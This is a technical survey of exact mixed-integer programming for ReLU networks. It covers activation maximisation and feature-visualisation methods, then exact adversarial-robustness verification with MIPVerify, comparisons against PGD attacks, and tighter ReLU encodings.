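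Very loose limits can make the answer wrong, which is one reason to avoid using limits. Solvers accept a binary variable as zero if it is within a small tolerance of it, often 0.000001. Turner and colleagues point out that with limits of plus and minus a billion, this tolerance would let a ReLU whose true output is 0 take any value up to about 1,000. They add that such errors are uncommon in practice because the solver usually fixes the binary variables exactly as it branches.

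To see how large a network their package could handle, they added hidden layers of 16 ReLUs until the solver needed 30 minutes or more. In their adversarial task, the solver maximised a wrong digit's lead over the right one on 256-pixel MNIST images, within an L1 budget. Both encodings reached six hidden layers, or 96 ReLUs.

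## What a provably maximal input shows about a unit

The provably optimal images that Fischetti and Jo found contained no recognisable pattern, whereas gradient methods often produce images with recognisable fur, eyes or balls. They differ mainly because the two methods solve different problems.

### Why exact maxima look like noise

When pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a first-layer unit is most active if the pixels with positive weights are white and the rest are black. Each pixel adds to the weighted sum independently, so this holds however small a weight is.

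For example, a unit might have four input pixels with weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7) and no bias. The image that maximises its activation is (1, 0, 1, 0), which gives 0.95. The third pixel is as white as the first, although the first contributes 0.9 and the third only 0.05. If only one pixel can be lit, the best image is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the activation is still 0.90. If the norm is fixed at 1, as in Erhan and colleagues' method, the best image is about (0.79, −0.09, 0.04, −0.61), which shows the relative sizes of the weights.

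In a full-size image, pixels with small weights can make up most of what a viewer sees. Suppose 50 pixels have a weight of 0.2 and another 400 have tiny weights, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01. The optimal image lights the 250 pixels with positive weights. The 200 with tiny weights add only 2 to a total activation of 12.

MNIST makes this worse because many of its pixels never change in any training image, as Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023) point out in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the value of its pixel. If a pixel is always 0, its weight gets no signal from the data and normally keeps its random initial sign. An exact maximum over the pixel range therefore lights about half of these pixels because of how the weights were initialised, not because of anything the network learned about digits.

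Much the same happens in deeper layers. For a fixed activation pattern, a unit's activation is a linear function of the pixels, g₁x₁ + … + gₘxₘ + c, where g is the gradient. If no ReLU is at its switching point at the maximum, every pixel with a positive gradient is 1 and every pixel with a negative gradient is 0. Otherwise some pixels can have intermediate values, but only a few. A linear program over a bounded region has an optimal solution at a corner, and at a corner of an m-dimensional region at least m constraints hold with equality. Each is either a ReLU at its switching point or a pixel at 0 or 1, so a corner solution has at most as many intermediate pixels as ReLUs at their switching points.

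In Fischetti and Jo's visualisation network, a unit in the third hidden layer has 16 ReLUs beneath it, so it has an optimal image in which at least 768 of the 784 pixels are pure black or white. The small network from the first section has only one pixel, which can have an intermediate value at the maximum, x = 0.8, because y₃ switches on exactly there.

The fast gradient method uses the same sign rule, so unconstrained maxima and adversarial perturbations tend to look alike. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, attribute the noise largely to gradients with strong high-frequency components, meaning fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of it to pooling and to convolutions that skip pixels, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They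 say nobody fully understands the effect.

### How gradient methods produce readable images

Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. Plain gradient ascent gave them noise even when they tuned the step size carefully. They describe the remedies as a spectrum from no restriction to a search through real photographs.

Smoothness penalties are among the weaker restrictions on the image. The usual one is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after every step has a similar effect, and both methods also suppress genuine edges.

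Random transformations instead favour images that still excite the unit after a small change. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. These changes usually eliminate patterns that depend on the exact position of single pixels.

A learned prior is more restrictive. The search can run over the inputs of a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images. The results look the most like photographs, but a viewer cannot tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator.

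Olah and colleagues also changed the search variables using a Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). They ran gradient ascent on the wave coefficients, scaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy, which produced much better images. A change of variables leaves the objective and its optima unchanged, and affects only which local optimum the search approaches and how fast. Olah and colleagues could not tell which effect mattered. They found that the activation kept rising when they allowed exponentially more steps, so the search had not converged. Some of the clarity may therefore depend on stopping short of the maximum. An exact solver would gain nothing from the new variables because it would find the same optimum either way.

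The method works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that it fails on large modern classifiers however many transformations they add. They averaged the Fourier magnitudes of images made this way for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) and found far more energy at high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs. Their own method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every frequency at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

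maximise the average of a(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) over the phases φ,

where F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into an image, r holds the fixed magnitudes and τ is a random transformation. This halves the number of variables and leaves no penalty weight to tune. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with experiments on human vision, in which people recognise objects by phase much more than by magnitude.

Both methods are still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi applied Fourier variables and random transformations to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They report recognisable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples for all four models, though the transformer's images are more diffuse. This fits poorly with Fel and colleagues' conclusion, but it is hard to say who is right because both groups illustrate their claims with selected pictures.

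Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO as one step in explaining a classifier's decision in words. They find the six units that contribute most to the decision, generate an image that excites all six, and match it to short descriptions such as "whisker spots". For a vision transformer, top-1 accuracy on the generated images was only 0.11, but it rose to 0.99 when they replaced the units with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is an added network that re-expresses a layer's activations so that only a few features are active at once. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, also applies activation maximisation to such features, and shows an image developing from random noise into golf balls.

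In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) optimised images for network-based models of the human visual cortex and showed them to volunteers in a brain scanner. The images reliably raised activity in the targeted regions. An image used for this purpose has to raise that activity, but it need not be the best possible one or make sense to a viewer.

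### Which of these changes fit an integer program

An exact solver could also search for readable images if linear constraints could express the same restrictions. Only some of them are easy to express this way. The counts in the table are for a 28 × 28 image.

| Change to the problem | Linear form? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation with absolute differences | Yes | 1,512 continuous variables, one per pair of neighbours |
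| Average over K fixed shifts, rotations or rescalings | Yes | K copies of the network |
| Fourier coefficients as variables | Yes | Little, but the optimum stays the same |
| Upper limit on each Fourier magnitude | Approximately | Several inequalities per frequency |
| Fixed Fourier magnitudes (MACO) | No | Over a thousand binary variables for a rough approximation |
| Limit on the number of lit pixels | Yes | 784 binary variables |
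| Learned generator | Only if it is piecewise linear | One binary variable per unstable ReLU in the generator |

Total variation adds the least computation because it needs no binary variables. The random transformations are also linear, since shifting or rotating an image replaces each pixel with a weighted average of others, but each version of the image needs its own copy of the network. Shifts of up to two pixels in each direction give 25 versions, which turns 24 hidden ReLUs into 600, more than the 496 at which Aftabi and colleagues' solver failed.

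MACO does not fit because it fixes the magnitude of each frequency's coefficient. If a and b are the coefficient's real and imaginary parts, they must satisfy a² + b² = r², which is a circle. Linear constraints without binary variables can describe only convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members, and a circle does not. Replacing each circle with an eight-sided outline would take about three binary variables for each of roughly 390 independent frequencies. The condition a² + b² ≤ r² is much easier to handle because it describes a disc, which is convex. It would still prevent any frequency from being stronger than in an average photograph, which is the part of MACO that keeps out the noise.

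### Limiting the number of lit pixels

Zhao and colleagues added a limit on lit pixels to the usual encoding of a ReLU network. Their program is

maximise the score of class i, subject to xⱼ ≤ vⱼ for every pixel j and v₁ + … + v₇₈₄ ≤ N,

where each vⱼ is 0 or 1, so that at most N pixels are lit. They maximise class scores, but the same constraints would work for a hidden unit.

In the pictures for the digits 0 and 1, the shape is easier to recognise with 20 lit pixels than with 10. The limit on lit pixels removes clutter, but it also hides information. In the four-pixel example with one lit pixel, the other three are all black although their weights are −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, so the picture doesn't show which pixels must be dark and which hardly matter.

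They wanted to choose a small set of pixels on which to train new classifiers. They solved the program for each of the ten classes in turn, letting later classes reuse earlier pixels without penalty, and combined the selections. An optional constraint divides the image into a k × k grid of squares and spreads the lit pixels evenly among them. With N = 50 lit pixels and k = 2, each quarter gets 12 or 13.

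The networks in these programs had two hidden layers of 10 or 20 ReLUs each. For the larger network with a limit of 100 lit pixels, the solver Gurobi took less than 15 seconds per program on a laptop with a 10-core processor. That is fast for a program with 784 binary variables for the pixels and up to 40 for the ReLUs, which suggests that limiting the number of lit pixels need not make the search much harder.

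They then trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs on only the selected pixels. The table shows test accuracy on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and compares this selection with three simpler ways of choosing pixels.

| Pixels kept | Integer program | Random | Brightest on average | Largest total weight | All 784 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 | 86.6% | 77.4% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
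| MNIST, 100 | 91.2% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 95.7% |
| FashionMNIST, 50 | 77.9% | 77.2% | 49.6% | 73.8% | 86.3% |
| FashionMNIST, 100 | 82.3% | 80.6% | 58.4% | 80.3% | 86.3% |

The integer program comes first in every row, but its figures are the best of several settings. Without the spreading constraint, its accuracy on MNIST with 50 pixels was at most 80.6%, slightly below that of the 50 brightest pixels. So the advantage on MNIST came from the constraint, which Zhao and colleagues added because they expected useful pixels to be spread out, rather than from exact maximisation with few pixels. On FashionMNIST, the program was barely better than a random choice.

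Classifiers with fewer input pixels were also harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues measured the minimum adversarial distortion in L∞ for 100 MNIST images, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each. The distortion averaged 0.161 with 50 pixels and 0.101 with all 784. They did not test randomly chosen pixels, so the gain may come from using fewer pixels rather than from which pixels were used.

### Whether the images help people predict a unit

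Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested readable images with a prediction task. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered to reduce the unit's activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that excites the unit more. Someone who understands what the unit detects should be able to see which square hides it.

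Five groups of fifty online participants took part. Four groups each saw nine reference images for the unit: images made with Olah and colleagues' method, the photographs that activate the unit most, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. The fifth group saw no reference images.

Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those with synthetic images were right 67% of the time (68% in the paper's abstract), and the other three groups scored 66% to 67%. Only the difference from the group without references was statistically significant. Two of the researchers took the test in all five conditions and scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. A rule that ignores the unit and chooses the copy in which the main object remains visible scored 63%.

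The synthetic images therefore help a little, but no more than ordinary photographs do. In an earlier experiment by the same group, with a different task, photographs helped more. The reference images did not include exact maxima, which would probably help less because participants have to recognise a common feature in the references before they can look for it in the photograph.

### What the true maximum leaves open

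Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. They built a six-unit circuit from a unit that responds to feathers, a unit that responds to doughnuts and a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. The classifier's output switches off the ReLU that passes on the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph, and the ReLU that passes on the feather signal when it is synthetic. The final unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Adding such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception-V1 reduced its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

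Their other construction needs no classifier. It adds a ReLU with a bias so negative that it switches on only at activations that natural images never produce. With this they made all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

A proof of optimality does not protect against either trick. The added ReLU works because optimised images excite a unit more than photographs do, and a true maximum excites it at least as much as any image found by gradient search. In the doughnut circuit, the designer could amplify the doughnut signal until its maximum exceeds that of the feather signal. The solver would then return a doughnut-like image with a valid proof, and the user would still be wrong about the unit.

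Few networks contain such circuits, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked at an ordinary Inception-V1. Each unit in its last layer has a known class, so they could compare how the unit's visualisation and photographs of that class activate each earlier layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The visualisation therefore excites the final unit largely by a different route from photographs. The test covers only one network and one visualisation method. Exact maxima over the pixel range, with almost every pixel black or white, would probably not produce activations any closer to those from photographs.

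The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues apply directly to exact optimisation because they assume that the search succeeds. The user receives an input where the function f is highest, one where it is lowest, and both values, and has to predict f elsewhere. Always guessing the midpoint of the two values gives an error of at most half the range. The theorems show that no other rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case error for neural networks in general, for trained networks or for piecewise-linear functions, which include every unit of a ReLU network. For each function in these classes, there is another with the same two extreme points and values that makes the prediction fail. The result also holds for the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The user can predict f reliably if it is constant or a linear function of a single input, but not if it is a linear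 function of several inputs.

For example, the four-pixel unit has a maximum of 0.95 at (1, 0, 1, 0) and a minimum of −0.8 at (0, 1, 0, 1). A unit with weights (0.05, −0.7, 0.9, −0.1) has the same extreme points and values, so perfect visualisations of the maximum and minimum are identical for the two units. But for the image (1, 0, 0, 0), the original unit's activation is 0.9, close to its maximum, while the other unit's is 0.05, nearer its minimum than its maximum.

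These worst-case results show that a misleading function exists, but not that trained units usually mislead. They limit only what a user can infer from the two extremes. Anyone who can run an integer program on a network also has its weights and can run further queries with the solver.

### Asking the solver for more than one image

The maximum value is useful even when the image cannot be interpreted. If it is 0, the unit is stably off, and removing it leaves the network's output unchanged. If it is far above the unit's highest activation on a dataset of photographs, the unit has a large range of activations that those photographs never reach, and there is little reason to trust a visualisation from that range.

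A solver can also find the lowest and highest values each pixel can take in images that reach, say, 90% of the maximum activation. For the original four-pixel unit, the first pixel must lie between 0.89 and 1 and the fourth between 0 and 0.14. The second can be anything up to 0.95, and the third can have any value. These ranges show which pixels matter, and they distinguish the unit from the one with the same extremes. Finding them means solving two programs per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST image. At one second each, that is about 26 minutes per unit.

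*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the single maximiser with a collection of images, but weights them by how natural they are. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) is the activation, the method draws images with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(β·s(x)). A larger β favours higher activations. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to that of natural images in Kullback-Leibler divergence. As a toy case, suppose each pixel of a "natural" four-pixel image is black or white at random. With β = 3, the average image is about (0.94, 0.43, 0.54, 0.11), which again shows the sizes of the unit's weights.

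For real photographs, p(x) has no simple formula, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into realistic images step by step, and steer it towards high activation. They tried this on features of DINOv3, a large vision model. The method does not prove that the resulting image is a maximum, and it is again somewhat unclear which parts of the image come from the feature and which from the generator.

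The other 2025 and 2026 papers discussed here do not compute proven maxima either. Recent studies that do so for hidden units seem rare, if any exist.

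## Exact robustness of image classifiers with MIPVerify

Exact optimisation is more useful for adversarial examples than for feature visualisation, where a proven maximum is of limited use if nobody can interpret the image. For adversarial examples, it establishes whether any image within the budget fools the network. Tjeng and colleagues wrote MIPVerify, a publicly available Julia program, to answer this question for every image in a test set. Fischetti and Jo's solver needed an hour or more for a network with 186 hidden units, whereas MIPVerify handled some classifiers with thousands of ReLUs in a few seconds per image. The two programs encode ReLUs in equivalent ways, so most of the difference comes from how they compute the limits l and u on each ReLU's input.

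### Tightening the limits in stages

Where Fischetti and Jo solved two integer programs for each unit to find its limits, Tjeng and colleagues use two cheaper procedures.

Interval arithmetic is the faster procedure. To find the upper limit of a unit's weighted sum, it sets each incoming value to its upper limit if the weight is positive and to its lower limit if the weight is negative. This takes only multiplications and additions, but it treats the incoming values as independent, so the limits become looser from layer to layer. The slower procedure solves a linear program that maximises or minimises the weighted sum over the LP relaxation of all earlier layers. It accounts for the fact that the incoming values all depend on the same image.

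Beyond a certain point, a tighter limit has no value. If the upper limit is −0.1, the ReLU is off, and lowering the limit to −0.3 would not change the encoding. MIPVerify therefore stops as soon as it knows the sign. For each ReLU, it goes through these steps:

1. Compute the upper limit by interval arithmetic. If it is zero or less, the ReLU is stably off, so stop.
2. Compute the lower limit in the same way. If it is zero or more, the ReLU is stably on, so stop.
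3. If the sign is still open, compute the upper limit again with a linear program, and stop if it is zero or less.
4. Compute the lower limit with a linear program, and stop if it is zero or more.
5. If the sign is still open, give the ReLU a binary variable and use the best limits found.

Tjeng and colleagues call this progressive bounds tightening. Interval arithmetic is already exact in the first layer because the pixels vary independently, so MIPVerify skips the linear programs there.

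The small network from the first section illustrates the steps. Suppose its output f feeds a further unit, y₄ = ReLU(f(x) − 0.5), and the original input is 0.2 with a budget of 0.5, so x lies between 0 and 0.7. In that range y₁ is at most 0.4, y₂ is at most 0.1 and y₃ is off. Interval arithmetic puts f between 0 and 0.4 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the sum that enters y₄ lies between −0.5 and 0.2 and could be positive or negative. The linear program accounts for the fact that y₁ and y₂ cannot both be large for the same x. It gives an upper limit of 0.4 for f, so the sum is at most −0.1. The ReLU is therefore stably off and needs no binary variable, and there is no need to compute its lower limit with the linear program.

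If x could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, y₄ could be on or off, so it would need a binary variable no matter how precise the limits were. MIPVerify therefore computes new limits for each image and each budget, whereas Fischetti and Jo reused one set for all images.

MIPVerify treats the ten class scores similarly. Once the limits show that a label can never have the highest score, it drops that label and stops refining the limits on its score.

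### How much time each part saves

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each of these choices by removing them one at a time. They used an MNIST digit classifier trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.1. It had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 units and 4,804 ReLUs in total. The times are averages per image.

| Version | Computing limits | Main search | Total | Cases searched | Timed out |
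|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs without interval arithmetic first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Limits for the whole pixel range | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.5% |
| Symmetric limits, −M and M | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

With the full method, almost all the time goes into calculating limits. For over 95% of the images, the solver then reaches an answer without splitting the problem into cases. Interval arithmetic halves the preparation time and leaves the main search time almost unchanged, as expected, since it skips only useless refinements.

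Using limits that hold over the whole pixel range made verification about 16 times slower per image. That time excludes the 3,593 seconds spent once on computing limits shared by all images, which would add only about 0.4 seconds per image over the 10,000 MNIST test images.

Symmetric limits had the largest effect. Some earlier programs replaced the limits l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For example, if a ReLU's weighted sum runs from −0.8 to 0.2, the true output at a sum of 0 is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs of up to 0.16 with the ReLU's own limits and up to 0.4 with the symmetric ones. The looser constraints also enter the linear programs for later layers, which probably explains why most of the extra time went into computing limits rather than into the main search.

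None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so Tjeng and colleagues used these tests instead of a direct comparison. They expect MIPVerify to be at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's program, which used separate limits for each side but not the restricted range. This speedup is plausible, but they did not measure it.

MIPVerify found the minimum distortion 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on two small MNIST networks, one with two hidden layers of 20 units and the other with three, although the Reluplex times came from another group's paper. The same test included several incomplete verifiers, which certify a distance within which no adversarial example exists. In L∞, the best certified distance was less than half the true minimum.

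The choice of solver also affects how fast MIPVerify runs and how many images it can decide. With Gurobi, it decided every image for the network in the table and took 3.5 seconds on average. With Cbc, an open-source solver, it took 18.9 seconds and left about 0.5% of the images undecided. With GLPK, also open-source, it took 35.8 seconds, left almost 4% undecided and found fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

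### Exact adversarial error, and what PGD missed

Adversarial error is 100% minus adversarial accuracy. It is the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies for at least one change within the budget, including images it misclassifies unchanged. An attack gives only a lower bound on this figure, and an incomplete verifier gives only an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact figure for an MNIST classifier under L∞ changes.

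The table shows four networks with the architecture described above, each trained for the perturbation budget at which it was tested. The earlier upper bounds come from a relaxation without branching. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images for which PGD found no adversarial example, excluding images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

| Budget ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Earlier upper bound | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
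|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 43% |

At ε = 0.1, the difference between PGD and the exact figure is 27 images out of 10,000, and PGD's estimate of 4.11% would have been good enough for many purposes. At ε = 0.4, PGD failed to find adversarial examples for 976 images that had them, so relying on it would have given an adversarial accuracy of 61% instead of 51%. On all eleven combinations of network and budget that Tjeng and colleagues tested, MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which it had failed.

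The PGD attack was weak by later standards. In their analysis of the misses, Tjeng and colleagues ran it from a single random starting point per image and do not state the number of steps. The main comparison probably used the same attack. By contrast, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) describes an attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts.

Restarts could have closed much of the gap, but the published figures do not show how much. The effect lies between two extremes. If every vulnerable image at ε = 0.4 had the same 57% chance of yielding an adversarial example from one random start, ten starts would miss only about 0.02% of them. If PGD instead succeeded from almost any start on 57% of those images and from almost none on the rest, ten starts would hardly help.

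Even with restarts, the attack can miss adversarial inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* shows an image of an eight that a seemingly robust network still classified correctly after the attack with 200 steps and 10 restarts at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search found a change within the same ε that made the network classify it as a two. This single image was chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how common such cases are.

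### Why PGD misses examples near the edge of the budget

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion, into bins of width 0.01, and calculated how often PGD succeeded in each bin. PGD succeeded very often when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as the minimum distortion approached ε. For the same minimum distortion, PGD also succeeded less often against networks trained for larger budgets.

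They explain this using basins of attraction. The basin of an adversarial example is the set of starting points from which gradient steps lead to it. PGD succeeds only if its random start lies in such a basin. If the nearest adversarial example is much closer to the original image than the perturbation limit, adversarial images probably fill more of the permitted region, and their basins cover more of the possible starting points.

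The size of the adversarial area cannot fully explain why PGD fails. If the network were linear over the permitted region, the gradient would be the same everywhere, and PGD would reach the best corner from any start, even if only a tiny area around that corner were adversarial. PGD fails because the network is nonlinear over the region and the search stops at a local maximum below the global one. A local maximum is good enough if the wrong label outscores the correct one there. When the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the budget, the wrong label usually leads by only a small margin even at the global maximum, so it does not lead at lower maxima.

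The small network fits this pattern. Starting from x = 0.2 with a budget of 0.6, PGD failed because it stopped at the lesser peak, where f = 0.4. Class B began at f = 0.5, and its nearest input was about 0.567 away. If class B began at f = 0.3 instead, its nearest input would be 0.1 away. PGD would still stop at the lesser peak, but that peak would now be in class B, so the attack would succeed.

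Judging a defence by PGD alone is therefore risky. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could train a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget. The network would then appear robust at that budget when tested with PGD, even though it is not.

### Unstable ReLUs and the cost of a proof

Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify can handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs. They used a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, on average, about 96,122 ReLUs were stably on, 9,468 were stably off, and 1,906 (1.8%) were unstable and each needed a binary variable. The solver reached its limit of 1,200 seconds on 0.31% of the test images.

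This network also mislabels 72.93% of the test images before any attack, so those images need no search for an adversarial example. The solver found adversarial examples for another 4.36% and proved that 22.40% were robust. The result therefore shows that an exact method can handle a large network under favourable conditions, but not that it can handle every network of that size.

The first five networks in the next table are MNIST classifiers at ε = 0.1, and the sixth is the CIFAR-10 network. "Relaxation" means training to minimise an upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, computed from a relaxation. "PGD" means training on adversarial examples found by PGD.

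| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, average | Labels ruled out | Time per image | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional | PGD | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large convolutional | Relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Two layers of 200 | PGD | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
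| One layer of 500 | Relaxation (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | Relaxation | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s | 77.29–77.60% |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the one trained with PGD has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took almost 40 times as long to verify. The solver also left 3% of the PGD-trained network's images undecided. These differences are unsurprising because training against a relaxation favours weights that make the relaxation tight, and a relaxation is exact for a stable ReLU. Training on PGD examples does not directly favour such weights.

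Solve time does not depend only on the number of unstable ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 network has the most, yet it took only 15 seconds per image. For at least half of its images the solver did not have to branch, because the relaxation was enough to determine the result without fixing any unstable ReLU as active or inactive. The solver could also rule out about seven labels in advance, compared with none for the network with one layer of 500 units.

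That network is among the smallest in the table, but it was the hardest to verify. The solver found adversarial examples for 14.36% of the test images (counting those the network already misclassified) and proved 69.19% robust. It ran for 20 minutes on each of the remaining 16.45% without reaching an answer. The true adversarial error is therefore between 14.36% and 30.81%. An incomplete verifier designed for this kind of network certified 372 of the undecided images, which lowers the upper bound to about 27.1%. An incomplete verifier can thus certify images that a complete one leaves undecided at its time limit, so it can be worth running both.

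Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in this network were close to zero. When they set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second to zero, the error without attack rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and the average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. The adversarial error of the thinned network lies between 15.03% and 18.26%. These bounds don't apply to the original network, because the two networks compute different functions, but a developer who needs a proof could use the thinned one instead.

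ReLU stability also depends on the perturbation budget. In the small convolutional network trained against a relaxation at ε = 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rises abruptly once the budget exceeds 0.102. The short verification time at 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to the time needed at larger budgets.

MIPVerify took about ten hours per test set on eight processor cores for the two MNIST networks whose robustness it determined exactly at every perturbation budget tested. Training each network on one graphics processor took time of the same order of magnitude. The test images can also be split across more computers.

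### Tighter encodings of a single ReLU

Later work tried to tighten the relaxation itself. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which the usual encoding is too loose.

For y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1, the sum inside the ReLU runs from −1.5 to 0.5. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the sum is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the usual relaxation allows any y up to 0.25. This relaxation depends on the inputs only through their sum, so it has to allow the same outputs at (1, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5). A limit of 0.25 is reasonable at (0.5, 0.5), which is halfway between (0, 0), where y = 0, and (1, 1), where y = 0.5. It is too loose at (1, 0), because a corner is not an average of other allowed inputs. The tightest possible relaxation includes y ≤ 0.5x₂, which makes y zero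 there. Anderson and colleagues also show that the excess can be arbitrarily large, even for a fixed number of inputs.

To remove it, they add one inequality for every subset I of the unit's inputs. When all weights are positive, it is

y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) + (b + Σ wⱼUⱼ)·a,

where i runs over the inputs in I and j over the others, Lᵢ and Uⱼ are the limits of the inputs, b is the bias, and a is the binary variable. (For a negative weight, the two limits of that input change places.) If I contains all the inputs, this is the familiar y ≤ z − l(1 − a). If I is empty, it is y ≤ u·a. In the example, the subset that contains only x₂ gives y ≤ x₂ − 0.5a. Adding this to y ≤ 0.5a gives 2y ≤ x₂, which is the missing constraint.

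A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, so Aftabi and colleagues could not build the full program. Anderson and colleagues instead start with the usual encoding and add inequalities only when the current solution of the relaxation violates them. They can find the most violated inequality by checking each input separately, which takes n comparisons instead of 2ⁿ. Input i belongs in I if wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − a)) is smaller than wᵢUᵢa.

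An older formulation is equally tight and avoids the many inequalities, but it gives every unit its own copy of all its inputs. The number of variables therefore grows with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers.

Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on two MNIST networks with 692 ReLUs each. One was trained normally and the other with L1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. For each of 100 images, the solver had 30 minutes to find the largest lead that one randomly chosen wrong label could gain over the right one at ε = 0.1. The table gives geometric means, which reduce the influence of the slowest runs.

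| Encoding | Ordinary training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Usual encoding, with Gurobi's own added inequalities | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Usual encoding, with the new inequalities | 174 s | 9 s |
| Copies of the inputs for each unit | 890 s | 1,120 s |

With the usual encoding, Gurobi failed to finish 79 of the 100 images for the ordinary network. With the new inequalities, it was seven times faster on that network and almost fifty times faster on the regularised one, where it finished every image within two minutes. Regularisation also helped greatly on its own, raising the share of stable ReLUs from 27.8% to 73.1%. The regularised network had slightly higher test accuracy as well (98.0% against 97.2%).

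The gain was less useful on a larger network, which Anderson and colleagues tested in a shorter version of the paper. The network's layers resemble those of MIPVerify's small convolutional network, but it had ordinary training. They did not try to solve these problems completely and compared only the upper bounds on the wrong label's lead before branching. An upper bound below zero would prove that the wrong label cannot win. The average bound was 302 after 3 seconds without added inequalities, 255 after 8 seconds with the new inequalities, and 247 after 613 seconds with Gurobi's own inequalities. With copies of the inputs, the solver could not finish even the first linear program within 30 minutes.

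A bound of 255 is still far from zero, although the budget was only about 0.04. MIPVerify settled every test image at a budget of 0.1 for a network of similar size, in 3.5 seconds on average. The main difference is probably that the network MIPVerify checked was trained for robustness, which can evidently matter more than how tightly a program encodes the network, though other differences between the experiments may also contribute.

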